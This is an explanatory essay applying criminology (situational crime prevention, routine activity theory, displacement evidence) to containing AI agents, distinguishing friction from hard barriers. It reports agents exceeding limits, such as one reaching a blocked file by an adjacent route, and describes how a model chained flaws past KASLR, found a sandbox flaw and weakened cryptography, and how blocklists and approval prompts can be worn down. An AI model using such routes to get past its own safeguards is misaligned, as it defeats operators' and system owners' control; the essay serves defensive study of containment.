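# Friction and Hard Barriers as Controls on Persistent AI Agents

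## AI agents, safeguards and the study of crime opportunities

The two broad kinds of safeguard against unwanted acts are friction, which makes an act slower, more expensive or more tedious but leaves it possible, and hard barriers, which make the act impossible as long as their design holds. For example, a public website might limit how many files a visitor can download and answer further requests with a waiting period and a puzzle. Someone who wants one more table for a report will try a few times and give up after ten minutes. An AI agent, a program that uses a language model to work through a task in many steps, can keep trying overnight. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) describes single agents that worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours, and one that met a block on a download and then fetched the same public file by another route.

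Criminologists have spent about fifty years studying how offenders respond when a crime becomes harder to commit. Some give up, and others go elsewhere. How much of that evidence applies to an AI agent that does not tire, and which safeguards still work against it?

### What an agent is and who sets its limits

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when developers connect it to software that lets it act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes agents as models that developers have configured to plan, reason and use tools over repeated steps, towards goals that users often state in ordinary language. Definitions otherwise vary a good deal. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 widely used products and set practical thresholds for including them. A product had to do most of its work without step-by-step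 direction, make at least three tool calls on its own, and cope with loosely worded instructions. It also had to be able to change things on a computer, which matters most for safeguards because an agent with this ability can carry out bad advice as well as give it.

An agent acts through tools such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a web browser and a memory for notes. Network access determines which other machines the agent can reach through these tools, and credentials (passwords and access keys) determine what it can do on them. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and programs the agent can reach. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* attributes an agent's behaviour to four layers: the model, the harness (the code that connects the model to everything else), the tools and the environment. The same agent has access to different data on a company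 laptop than on a personal phone, and a well-trained model can still cause trouble through an overly permissive tool.

Several parties share control over an agent and its environment. The developer trains the model and often builds the sandbox. The organisation deploying the agent chooses its permissions, and the user supplies the task. Staufer and colleagues place the user's role on a scale from operator, who directs the work closely, to observer, who only watches. The owners of the websites and servers the agent visits set their own limits, usually without knowing what the other parties have chosen.

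Two recent documents take different approaches to safeguards for agents. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026), Anthropic wants fixed limits on files, network and execution environment, and does not want safety to rest solely on permission prompts or the model's own conduct. In *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber agencies from four other countries ask organisations that deploy agents to work out in advance what could go wrong, and to consider whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all. Outsiders often cannot check what limits are in place. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries in their index.

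### Two situations that look alike from outside

People often confuse two quite different problems. In one, a person uses AI to defeat somebody else's safeguard. A fraudster who has an agent try thousands of stolen passwords is an ordinary offender with a new tool. In the other, a user gives an agent a legitimate task, and the agent exceeds its own limits while pursuing it, although nobody asked it to.

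In *A Criminology of Machines*, Campedelli (2025) starts from an older division into crimes with AI, crimes against AI and crimes by AI, and observes that most of the literature still treats a human as in charge throughout. Campedelli then distinguishes systems that people deliberately build for illicit ends from "unplanned emergent deviance", which arises when agents interact in ways no designer intended. The second category concerns groups of agents, but the distinction between intended and unintended breaches also applies to a single agent.

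The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Police can look for the fraudster, and the prospect of arrest may deter him. When an agent strays from an innocent assignment, there is no one to deter at the moment of the breach, so the useful changes are to the agent's task, permissions and surroundings. But the website's owner sees much the same stream of automated requests in both cases and needs a safeguard that works against either. Once the fraudster delegates the tedious work to an agent, his own patience no longer limits how many attempts he makes.

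An AI agent that strays from a legitimate task is the harder case for criminology because most of the discipline's theories, except those in one branch, begin with why a person offends.

### Situational crime prevention

Situational crime prevention reduces crime by changing the settings in which it happens rather than the people who commit it. The British criminologist Ronald Clarke, its main architect, recounts in *Situational Crime Prevention* (1997) that the idea grew out of disappointing research on rehabilitation at the Home Office, the British interior ministry, in the 1960s and 1970s. Researchers noticed that whether a boy absconded from a probation hostel or training school seemed to depend more on how the institution ran than on his personality or background. If institutions could prevent misconduct by design, perhaps shops and transit systems could prevent theft and vandalism the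 same way.

The Home Office set out the programme in a 1976 report, *Crime as Opportunity*. One of its examples was damage to buses in Manchester. The textbook chapter *Situational measures and mechanisms* reports that, on the upper deck, the rear seats of buses with only a driver suffered more than twenty times as much damage as the front seats of buses that also had a conductor. Differences between the passengers could not account for a gap that large.

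Under Clarke's formal definition, situational measures target a highly specific form of crime, alter the immediate environment as systematically and permanently as possible, and make the crime harder, riskier, less rewarding or less excusable "as judged by a wide range of offenders". Clarke illustrates the need for specificity with a study of burglary in a British city. Thieves after cash and jewellery travelled on foot and targeted older houses near the centre, while thieves after televisions drove to newer suburbs and needed somewhere discreet to park. Better locks might address the first kind of burglary, but the second called for a different layout of roads and parking.

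The definition rests on a modest version of rational choice theory, which Clarke developed with Derek Cornish. They assumed that offenders act for a purpose and take some account of effort, risk and reward, within the limits of their time, ability and information. They did not assume careful calculation, and they allowed for moral scruples, since many people who would take small items from an employer would never rob a stranger. Interviews with burglars gave the approach some early support, because avoiding effort and risk played a large part in how they picked targets. Other criminologists accept that settings matter but doubt that calculation explains everything, and they treat moral and emotional cues as separate causes.

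Clarke and Cornish expanded a list of twelve techniques to twenty-five, in five groups. For each, the table gives one example used against human offenders, taken from the textbook chapter, and a counterpart for AI agents that follows Lemieux and Abouzeid's analysis.

| Group | Against human offenders | For AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the effort | Steering-column locks | A sandbox whose isolation someone has verified |
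| Raise the risk | Burglar alarms | Monitoring that plays no part in the agent's training reward |
| Reduce the reward | Ink tags that spoil stolen clothes | Scoring that checks what it is supposed to reward |
| Reduce provocation | Separate enclosures for rival fans | Tasks that have a permitted solution |
| Remove excuses | "Private Property" signs | Clear statements of what the agent may touch |

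Lemieux and Abouzeid caution that the evidence for the techniques in the right-hand column is limited. Developers have reported large improvements after changing their safeguards, but they changed several at once, so the results do not show that any single technique works. Ife, Davies and colleagues (2019) had already matched the groups to familiar computer security measures in *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime*, such as automatic software updates under "effort", but they had human offenders in mind.

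Two features of this tradition matter for AI agents. First, its measures mostly work by changing what offenders perceive. By the late 1990s Clarke had relabelled the headings as *perceived* effort and *perceived* risk, and the textbook chapter describes a property-marking scheme in three Welsh villages that seems to have cut burglary through publicity, although the real risk to burglars had not risen. Second, few of these measures make a crime impossible. They work when enough would-be offenders decide that the crime is no longer worth the trouble, so most of the evidence from humans is about friction rather than hard barriers.

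Critics objected from the start that offenders would go elsewhere. Criminologists call it displacement when a blocked act moves to another place, time, target, method or type of act. Clarke argued in 1997 that researchers had generally found rather little displacement.

### Offender, target, guardian

Routine activity theory developed separately in the United States. In 1979, Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson proposed that a predatory crime can happen only when a likely offender and a suitable target are in the same place at the same time, without a capable guardian. They used the idea to explain why residential burglary rose in America between 1960 and 1970, without having to assume that people had become more dishonest. More people lived alone and more women went out to work, so more homes were empty during the day, and televisions and other electrical goods had become easier to carry.

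Criminologists later added two more roles. A handler can restrain the offender, such as a mother whose son would rather not misbehave in front of her. A place manager, such as a car-park attendant or a landlord, controls the setting. The guardian protects the target and must be both present and capable of doing so, although, according to the textbook chapter, dummy cameras have sometimes been convincing enough to deter offenders.

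Lemieux and Abouzeid apply these roles to AI agents as follows:

- The handler is whoever constrains the agent through instructions, monitoring and operational controls. This is usually the developer, or the operator once the agent is in use.
- The place manager is whoever runs the environment in which the agent works and decides what it can connect to. That may be the developer again, an outside firm that hosts a test, or the operator of a public software registry.
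- The guardian is whoever defends the system that the agent might reach, typically its owner's security team.

The scheme is useful in practice because it assigns work by position. It shows who could have intervened without first having to decide what the agent was "trying" to do, and it includes parties other than the developer. In the largest incident of 2026 that Lemieux and Abouzeid examined, they judge that all of these positions were unfilled at once. Some of the theory does not apply to AI agents. A mother's influence over her son depends on him caring what she thinks, and a monitoring program has no such influence over an agent. Criminologists have also argued for two decades about what "place" means on a network, where an offender and a target need not be near each other.

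### Why criminologists study machines

Campedelli argues that criminologists can no longer treat AI only as a tool for their own research or for offenders, as they did until recently. Companies already use autonomous agents in finance and logistics, agents increasingly interact with one another, and their interactions can produce harm that no one designed. In one of Campedelli's examples, which predates language-model agents, pricing algorithms in Germany's petrol market learned to keep prices high without any instruction to collude. *The Rise of Machine Criminology* makes a related proposal to shift attention from who is liable for an AI system's conduct to what causes it.

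One objection to both proposals is that crime involves intent, which language models lack. Campedelli answers with a definition of agency that does not require consciousness or intent. A system has agency if an observer can see that it interacts with its surroundings, operates autonomously and adapts. Campedelli also distinguishes deviant behaviour, which departs from expected norms, from unlawful behaviour, which breaks a codified rule, and criminal behaviour, which falls under criminal law. An agent that exceeds its permissions has deviated from a rule whether or not a court would recognise a crime.

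Ozer and Nti (2026) take the same approach in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*. In their experiments, they use criminological theories to measure behaviour, without claiming that a model feels temptation or stress. A model may take the same shortcut as a person simply because it serves the model's objective. Words such as "pursue", "try" and "give up" are likewise shorthand for behaviour when they describe an agent.

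Campedelli doubts that theories about people will carry over intact to AI agents, especially theories of how people learn crime from their associates, because machines have no guilt or empathy and can copy one another far faster than people can. Theories about settings assume less about the offender. Routine activity theory takes the supply of likely offenders as given, and Felson preferred "likely" to "motivated" to keep motive out of it. As one might expect, Lemieux and Abouzeid found that such theories matched the 2026 incidents better than theories that depend on emotion or social ties. However, their cases include only failures that someone noticed and disclosed, so the match makes the comparison plausible but cannot establish that the same causes are at work.

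Rational choice theory explains why friction works, but it is harder to apply to AI agents. A thief who walks away from a difficult lock saves himself time and trouble. Lemieux and Abouzeid point out that an agent bears no such burden when it keeps going. The burden falls on the developer, who pays for the computing, and on the owner of the system the agent is acting on.

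## What separates friction from a hard barrier

Safeguards that rely on attackers getting tired are the first to doubt if an agent can keep trying without effort. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reached this view in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, after testing the new Anthropic language model for about a month. When users asked it to, the model found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It wrote some attacks in hours that professional testers said would have taken them weeks.

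Software makers usually layer several defences, some of which make an attack tedious rather than impossible. Models running at large scale get through tedious steps quickly. Carlini and colleagues therefore warn that safeguards whose value rests mainly on friction may become considerably weaker against attackers who use models, while hard barriers remain important. They had human attackers with AI tools in mind, but the reasoning also applies to an agent that strays from a legitimate task, because it depends on how much effort an attempt takes, not on who wanted it made. However, they define neither term, and one of their two examples of a hard barrier is debatable.

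### Work factor

The distinction is much older than language models. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder set out design principles for shared computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They borrowed one principle, work factor, from physical security analysts. It compares the work needed to get past a safeguard with the resources of the likely attacker.

Their example is a four-letter password, which is adequate against a person guessing by hand but nearly worthless against a computer. There are 26⁴, or 456,976, possibilities. Someone typing one guess every five seconds needs about 26 days without sleep to try them all. A computer that tries a million passwords per second needs less than half a second.

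Saltzer and Schroeder thought that the work factor principle applied only imperfectly to computers, because the work needed to defeat many mechanisms can't be calculated directly. One mechanism they describe is hardware that stores the lowest memory address a program may use and how far beyond it the program may go. The hardware checks every address the program tries to use and blocks any outside that range. A program can try to read its neighbour's memory a billion times and will be blocked every time. Systematic attack on such a mechanism may be "logically impossible", so an attacker has to use indirect means, such as waiting for the hardware to fail or searching for a mistake in its implementation. It is very hard to estimate how long that will take.

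The mechanism also depends on other mechanisms. A program that could change the two numbers could give itself access to the whole memory, so only a supervising program may change them. The processor keeps a marker that shows whether the supervising program is in control, and ordinary programs must not be able to set it freely. A mistake in the supervising program could defeat all these protections. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that focusing on mechanisms that are logically impossible to defeat may lead to "false confidence in the system as a whole".

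### A working definition

Suppose each attempt at a forbidden act costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*. If the attempts are independent and *p* stays the same, an attacker needs 1/*p* attempts on average, so the expected cost of success is *c*/*p*. If an attempt costs one cent and works once in 10,000 tries, the expected cost of success is $100.

A safeguard is friction if *p* is greater than zero. Designers can increase friction by raising *c*, for example with a fee or a waiting period, or by lowering *p*, for example with a longer password. The work factor compares *c*/*p* with the attacker's resources.

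A hard barrier is a safeguard for which *p* equals zero while its design assumptions hold. In that case *c*/*p* has no finite value, and an agent can't get past the barrier by spending more time or money. It can get past only if one of those assumptions fails.

The formula simplifies in several ways. Someone who never repeats a wrong password needs only about half as many guesses as 1/*p* suggests. Attackers also learn from failure, so *p* may rise as they go. And the formula covers only one method of attack, while the attacker can use another. Carlini and colleagues describe an attack on the operating system FreeBSD in which one step could have required guessing among 2³² values, or about 4.3 billion. Mythos Preview found a way to work out most of the answer and needed only a few guesses.

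Both *c* and *p* depend on the attacker as well as the safeguard. For a human intruder, *c* includes boredom and the fear of getting caught, while for an agent it is mostly a computing bill that somebody else pays. *p* depends on the attacker's skill. Anthropic had an earlier model, Opus 4.6, try to turn flaws it had found in the Firefox browser into working attacks, and the model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues reran the experiment with Mythos Preview, they got 181 working attacks. Both experiments used flaws in the same version of Firefox, so a measurement of friction can go out of date without any change to the safeguard.

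### Passwords, lists, instructions and prompts

A password with no limit on guesses is friction. If the system locks the account permanently after ten wrong guesses, the attacker's total chance against a random four-letter password is ten in 456,976, or about one in 45,700, and no further effort improves it. This is a mixed case because the attacker starts with a small chance, as with friction, but repetition soon stops helping, as with a hard barrier. But if the lock opens again after fifteen minutes, it only adds delay. If the attacker has a list of 45,700 accounts, ten guesses at each should open about one of them. A lockout also counts only guesses made through the login screen, so a thief who copies the password file can guess elsewhere. Some systems in Saltzer and Schroeder's day already stored passwords in a scrambled form that was hard to reverse, so a thief with the file would still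 have to work to recover them.

A blocklist names the addresses an agent may not reach, and an allowlist names the only ones it may. For any address on the blocklist, *p* is zero, but the agent's task rarely depends on reaching a particular address. If it needs a file, another site may hold a copy. Such an adjacent route, meaning another way to the same goal that remains open after one way closes, turns the blocklist into friction, because the agent can still succeed by finding an unlisted address. An allowlist also closes the addresses that nobody thought of, so it can count as a hard barrier to the rest of the internet if none of the permitted sites pass requests on to others. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out, for access rules in general, that a mistake in a list of permissions usually blocks something legitimate, which people soon notice, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets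 something through and may go unnoticed.

A missing network route is probably the clearest hard barrier of the group. If no connection exists, a request fails however often it is repeated. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview in a container (a walled-off software environment) with no access to the internet or other systems while it searched for flaws. When software does the isolating, however, the barrier depends on that software being sound. In the same tests, Mythos Preview found a flaw in a program that keeps virtual machines apart on shared servers. The program was written in a language that normally prevents this type of error, but any such program has to switch off that protection in a few sections to deal directly with the hardware, and the flaw was in one of them. Mythos Preview could not turn the flaw into a working attack.

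A written instruction, such as "do not open the payroll folder", can change whether an agent tries to open the folder. But it leaves both *c* and *p* as they were, so an agent that tries will succeed at once. The instruction is therefore neither friction nor a hard barrier. It is like the "Private Property" signs used in situational crime prevention, and it may work very well. But if an agent ignores the instruction in one run out of a thousand, a company that runs the agent ten thousand times a day should expect about ten breaches a day.

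Approval prompts are harder to classify. The software holds back an action until a person agrees to it. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary lists this kind of rule as a "prescript", whose purpose is to create an opportunity for human judgment and so discourage abuse. The software can be a hard barrier, because the action cannot run without a click. But the person who clicks is also part of the mechanism, and *p* is the chance that they approve something they should have refused. That chance probably rises with the number of requests. Making a request takes the agent almost no effort, while reviewing it takes some of the person's attention, so most of the friction falls on the person the prompt is supposed to help.

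### Keys that count as barriers

A cryptographic key is friction under this definition, because any guess could be right. But a 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, and a billion computers that each tried a billion keys per second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all. For practical purposes *p* is zero, so engineers reasonably treat such a key as a barrier.

The figure of 2¹²⁸ assumes that the attacker has no better method than trying every key. In practice, a message's security depends on the difficulty of the easiest known method. That difficulty can fall if a known method becomes easier to carry out or someone finds an easier one.

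RSA, a widely used form of encryption, mostly illustrates how a known method of attack becomes easier to carry out over time. An RSA public key contains a very large number that is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who recovers the primes can work out the private key. There are much faster ways to find them than trying every candidate, so RSA keys have to be long. According to *New RSA number factored*, an 862-bit RSA key is about as strong as an ordinary 74-bit key. Eric Lu factored a number of that size, the public challenge number RSA-260, in September 2026.

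The record lasted 16 days, until Weis announced on 19 September, in *RSA-896* (2026), that he had factored an 896-bit number with Claude's help. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) explains that Weis used the model to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors. The calculation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, equivalent to roughly 1,100 processors running at once. Claude's main contribution was to make an established method run well on hardware that *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) describes as otherwise idle.

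Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that in November, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found two ways to reduce the work needed to attack 1024-bit RSA. One makes it easier to forge signatures, and the other makes it easier to factor keys. Keys of 2048 bits and above remain secure against both. For a defender still using 1024-bit keys, the work factor has fallen even though the keys have not changed.

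A new method can weaken a system that has survived expert review, as happened with HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. Such schemes let computers check who sent a message. HAWK had come through two rounds of expert review over two years as a candidate for a US government standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Mythos Preview, working with one researcher who was not a specialist in the field, developed a better attack in about 60 hours for about $100,000. Earlier work had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's mathematical structure would permit an attack if someone could find it efficiently, but no one knew whether that was possible. One copy of the model dismissed the key idea too early, and a second copy made it work.

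For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected number of steps needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. At a billion steps per second, that cuts the time from 585 years to less than five minutes. Larger HAWK keys remained impractical to attack because the new method still takes exponentially longer as the key grows. Doubling the key size would restore the original level of security but remove much of what made HAWK attractive. No one had deployed HAWK. The Hacker News (2026) reported that HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme on 29 July, the day after Anthropic published.

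Some improvements of this kind make no practical difference. In the same project, Mythos Preview made the best attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for data, 200 to 800 times faster. The attack covers seven of the cipher's ten rounds of scrambling. Even with the speedup, it is infeasible because it requires the encryption of 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing, which nobody could collect.

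In the AES work, the model's persistence came partly from the researcher. The model at first would not engage with the problem, on the grounds that improvement was impossible. The researcher had to push it several times towards harder ideas, and it then ran for days. A defender who estimates *c*/*p* therefore has to allow for a person who pushes the model to continue.

### Address randomisation and the Linux tests

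Carlini and colleagues give two examples of hard barriers, W^X and KASLR. W^X is a rule that a region of memory may be modified or run as code, but never both at once. Repeating a request does not change the rule, so W^X fits the definition well.

It is debatable whether KASLR is friction or a hard barrier. It places the code and data of the kernel, the core of an operating system, at random positions in memory, so an attacker who can alter kernel memory does not know what is stored where. The number of possible positions is finite, so an attacker can guess correctly. Strictly speaking, KASLR therefore relies on a secret, as a password does, though a wrong guess is also liable to crash the machine, which deters guessing.

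The report that lists KASLR as a hard barrier also describes Mythos Preview getting past it on Linux. The model used a second flaw to learn the kernel's memory layout instead of guessing it, then exploited the first flaw. In nearly a dozen cases, it combined two, three or four flaws into a working attack on the Linux kernel. KASLR works only if nothing reveals the layout, which is hard to ensure in a program as large as a kernel. In one case, the kernel disclosed a location by design.

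Calling KASLR a hard barrier is still defensible. Repeating the original attack did not defeat it. The model needed a different flaw, and Saltzer and Schroeder had expected attackers to look for indirect approaches of this kind. KASLR also made the attack harder because the model had to discover the kernel's layout. The model could skip that step in the FreeBSD attack, since FreeBSD does not randomise its kernel's position. It would be more exact to say that KASLR gives the attacker two problems instead of one, as long as the layout stays secret.

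In the Linux tests, Mythos Preview found many flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans of the code it had not exploited any of them. Carlini and colleagues credit the kernel's layered defences. All of the successful Linux attacks they describe started from an ordinary user's access to the machine.

That result is less reassuring for containing agents. An agent with a shell already runs commands on a machine, so its position is more like that of the local user, for whom the attacks worked, than that of a stranger on the network.

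A run of failures also cannot prove that *p* is zero. If the scans had been 3,000 independent attempts, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, there would still have been a 5% chance that all of them failed. The real scans were neither independent nor identical, which weakens the inference further. They also involved only one model, in the spring of 2026, and Anthropic had updated it by July, according to The Hacker News. Testing can show that a supposed barrier is really friction, but showing that something is a hard barrier requires an argument about its design and evidence that the builders followed that design.

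### Whether every barrier is only friction

Sceptics can go further and argue that every real barrier consists of hardware, software and people, all of which have faults, so anyone who searches long enough will find one. On this view, *p* = 0 is true only of theoretical barriers, and an actual barrier is friction, though nobody has yet worked out how much effort it takes to get past it.

Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that no one knew how to build a system without flaws, and that penetration exercises on a large number of general-purpose systems had all found ways in. Mythos Preview has since made it possible to estimate roughly how much it costs to find a flaw. Carlini and colleagues ran it about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system with a strong reputation for security, for less than $20,000 in total. The most serious result was a 27-year-old flaw that would let an outsider crash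 a machine. At about $20 a run and one such find in a thousand runs, *c*/*p* comes to roughly $20,000. The successful run itself cost under $50, but no one could have known in advance which run it would be. The estimate is very rough because it rests on a single find, and the runs also turned up several dozen lesser findings.

The objection is hard to dispute as a claim about budgets, since a defender should assume that a well-funded attacker can buy a way past most barriers. It is less useful for deciding what to do after a safeguard fails, because a safeguard that an attacker overcame by spending enough needs a different remedy from one that had a flaw.

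Friction fails by cost when attempts become cheaper or the attacker has more money, even though the safeguard still works as designed. The defender then has to make attempts more expensive with a longer key or a longer wait, and do so again each time computing gets cheaper. These changes usually burden legitimate users too. Defenders can at least track the trend. Factoring records, for instance, show how close attackers are to breaking the keys in everyday use.

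A flaw can make a hard barrier fail without warning. Anyone who learns of the flaw may be able to exploit it on the first attempt. But the defender can repair it, which returns *p* to zero on that route. The money spent on finding the flaw then buys nothing more there, and ordinary users may never notice the repair.

Repeated attempts also help an agent more against friction, where enough of them make success almost certain, than against a hard barrier. If there is a 5% chance that a sandbox contains a flaw its agent can find, the agent's chance of escaping can never exceed 5%, however many times it tries and however many copies of it there are. More searching can bring the chance closer to that limit, but only an agent that is better at searching or a change to the sandbox can move the limit. A defender can lower it by inspecting the design before the agent starts. Saltzer and Schroeder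 recommended keeping protection mechanisms small and simple so that people could check them line by line.

Inspection can also mislead. Carlini and colleagues might have concluded from reading the FreeBSD code that a standard protection made the flaw harmless. They saw that the protection did not cover that part of the program only when the model produced a working attack. Defenders need to confirm that a barrier is present at the exact point where they rely on it.

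A longer key can restore a cryptographic scheme's protection when computing gets cheaper, or when someone finds a faster attack whose running time still grows exponentially with key length, as with HAWK. Some weaknesses lie so deep in the mathematics that it is better to replace the scheme. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced on 5 December that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They described these as flaws in the underlying mathematics that had always existed and that posed no immediate threat to the public. The protection had therefore always been weaker than people believed. The companies support a faster move to newer standards that rest on different mathematics, and plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

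The security of the newer standards is also uncertain. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, examined a separate attack on the lattice mathematics behind several of them. The attack needs a large quantum computer and, at the key sizes in use, far more computation than older attacks that are already impractical. But it suggests that longer keys would add less protection than experts had assumed. CIRG advises users to keep moving to the newer standards, choose the highest security level each application can support, and combine schemes with different mathematical foundations. It also recommends building systems that let engineers replace a failed scheme quickly.

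The reply to the sceptics is weakest on speed of repair. In April 2026, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. Even a finished patch protects only the machines that install it, and attackers can study it to learn where the flaw was. Carlini and colleagues note that much of the real-world harm comes from publicly known flaws whose fixes many systems have not yet applied. The sceptics are right about those systems for now, and the remaining protection is the time and money it takes to turn a published fix into an attack.

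## What added effort does to human offenders

For much of the twentieth century, most criminologists doubted that offenders would give up a crime just because it took more effort. Weisburd and Green, in *Measuring Immediate Spatial Displacement*, trace this view back at least to Edwin Sutherland, who in 1947 ranked opportunity as the least important way a situation affects crime. On this view, opportunities were practically unlimited and offenders were driven to take them, so closing a few would prevent little crime.

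In what critics call the "hydraulic" view, crime behaves like water under pressure, so blocking it in one place pushes the same amount out somewhere else. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's police guide *The Evidence on Displacement* links this view to theories that society instils criminal drives which offenders have to discharge, or that offenders need a steady income from crime. If the view were right, a better lock would protect its owner but shift the crime to a neighbour, and friction would not reduce crime overall. Officers in a Minneapolis experiment with extra patrols often expressed a version of this view, telling the researchers that crime was "just moving around the corner".

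The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing gives two counterexamples to the hydraulic view. It doubts that a casual shoplifter would travel to a distant supermarket because the local one had improved its security, or that commuters would take a longer route to work to speed. But these are minor offenses, and a supporter of the hydraulic view could reply that people with stronger motives behave differently. Partly for that reason, some of the best-known evidence on displacement concerns suicide, which is not a crime in Britain but is very strongly motivated.

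### The change in Britain's gas supply

Britain's domestic gas supply gradually became non-toxic in the 1960s and early 1970s. *The British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (Clarke and Mayhew, 1988) reports that annual suicides in England and Wales fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while most other European countries recorded increases. Gas accounted for 40% of suicides in 1963 and almost none by 1975.

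These figures allow a rough test of the hydraulic view. In 1963, about 2,290 deaths involved gas and about 3,430 did not. By 1975, nearly all of the 3,693 deaths involved other methods. Annual deaths by other methods had risen by around 260, while annual deaths by gas had fallen by almost 2,300. Even if displacement caused the entire rise, it would have offset about one-ninth of the fall in gas deaths. Population growth probably explains some of the rise.

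Clarke and Mayhew concluded that suicide depends on weakened moral restraints and on access to a method the person finds neither too difficult nor too repugnant. They argued that their findings were the clearest evidence so far that blocking an opportunity could prevent a deeply motivated act without people switching to other means, and that this strengthened the case for preventing crime in the same way.

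Gas supplies also became non-toxic in Scotland and the Netherlands, but the effect on total suicides seemed smaller there. To explain this, Clarke and Mayhew (1989) compared each country's overall suicide rate with its rate for all methods other than gas. They treated an increase in one alternative method as a sign of displacement, and a general increase across the other methods as a sign that suicide was becoming more common for unrelated reasons. They concluded that an unrelated increase had hidden the benefit of the safer gas.

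This reply is weaker than the original finding, because people who would otherwise have used gas might have turned to several different methods, which would have looked like a general increase. According to the US Department of Justice's abstract of the article, the evidence did not refute the displacement hypothesis.

Rising unemployment is a separate reason to expect more suicides by other methods. Between 1962 and 1971, unemployment in the United Kingdom rose while the suicide rate fell, contrary to earlier British experience and to recent trends in other developed countries. Kreitman and Platt, in *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain*, attributed this "British anomaly" to the change in the gas supply. When they excluded gas deaths, the usual pattern returned. Suicide by other means correlated with unemployment at +0.88 between 1955 and 1980, and at +0.70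 between 1964 and 1974, where +1 would be a perfect match.

That supports Clarke and Mayhew, because it suggests that economic conditions were raising suicides while the safer gas was reducing them. It doesn't rule out some displacement, though, because any two series that drift upwards together will correlate, and displaced deaths would have increased over the same years. Kreitman and Platt thought the link between unemployment and suicide was complex and probably largely indirect. For England and Wales, however, the argument is only about the cause of a fairly small increase. The total fell by more than a third, which is hard to explain on the hydraulic view.

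The change in gas supply removed one method altogether, so it was closer to a hard barrier than to added effort. Other methods remained available, but most people who might have used gas apparently did not turn to them. The case bears on added effort only indirectly, to the extent that people found the remaining methods more difficult.

### Locks and immobilisers

Vehicle security is closer to friction, and even simple changes to locks seem to have had large effects. *The great American car crime decline* (Farrell, 2025) cites a 1967 US presidential commission report on the 1965 Chevrolet, which was changed so that drivers could no longer switch the ignition off and leave it unlocked. In one city, thefts of the model were 50% lower than in the previous year.

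There is much better evidence for the electronic immobiliser, which stops an engine from starting unless it detects the right key. Thieves could still take a car in other ways, but these required more time, effort and risk. *The Engine Immobilizer* (Van Ours and Vollaard, 2013) measured the device's effect using a European Union rule that required it in all new passenger cars from October 1998. Manufacturers began to comply early, and the share of new cars in the Netherlands with an immobiliser rose from about 20% in 1994 to 100% in 1998.

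The rule created a natural experiment because it applied to cars according to when they were built, regardless of their risk of theft. Owners who choose to buy a security device may live in more dangerous areas or be more careful, so comparing cars with and without one would confuse these differences with the effect of the device. Van Ours and Vollaard used records of every car stolen in the Netherlands from 1995 to 2008 to calculate theft rates for 24 models. The device became standard in different models in different years, so they could separate its effect from those of a car's age, model and year of manufacture and the national trend in theft.

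The immobiliser reduced a car's risk of theft by an estimated 72%, but it also raised theft rates for older cars without the device by an estimated 26%. The estimated net reduction after allowing for this shift was 46%, so roughly a third of the benefit came at the expense of people with older cars.

The true increase for older cars could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to twice the estimate. The working paper's percentages also come directly from a logarithmic scale, which exaggerates large reductions. Converted properly, they become a reduction of about 51% for protected cars, an increase of 30% for older ones and a net reduction of 37%. *The engine immobiliser* (2016), the version published in the *Economic Journal*, reports a net reduction of 40%. It also reports that preventing one theft required fitting 34 cars with the device, at 50 euros each. That comes to 1,700 euros per theft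 prevented, compared with a cost to society of several thousand euros for each stolen car.

Van Ours and Vollaard also looked for other kinds of displacement. Motorcycle theft fell throughout the period, so there was no sign that large numbers of car thieves had switched to motorcycles. Anecdotal evidence suggested that only a minority took up other methods of stealing cars, such as breaking into homes for the keys. Thieves took about ten years to find a technical way around the device, and this required preparation and specialist knowledge.

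The immobiliser deterred some thieves more than others. The reduction in theft was about twice as large for the two cheapest classes of car as for the others. This fits police investigators' impression that people who wanted a joyride, or a way home after a night out, gave up more readily than professionals who stole cars to sell.

Farrell reports a similar pattern in Britain, where temporary theft largely disappeared but theft for resale or parts did not. Attempted thefts also began to fall later than completed ones, which suggests that some thieves kept trying for a while after the devices began to block them, and then stopped.

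Other studies found an effect in the same direction. Farrell quotes a 2015 systematic review by Brown in which 15 of 16 studies indicated that immobilisers had reduced vehicle theft. Some of those studies also found that theft shifted towards unprotected vehicles, but it still fell overall. In Farrell's own analysis of American industry data, theft of vehicles with immobilisers fell by 80% relative to a matched group.

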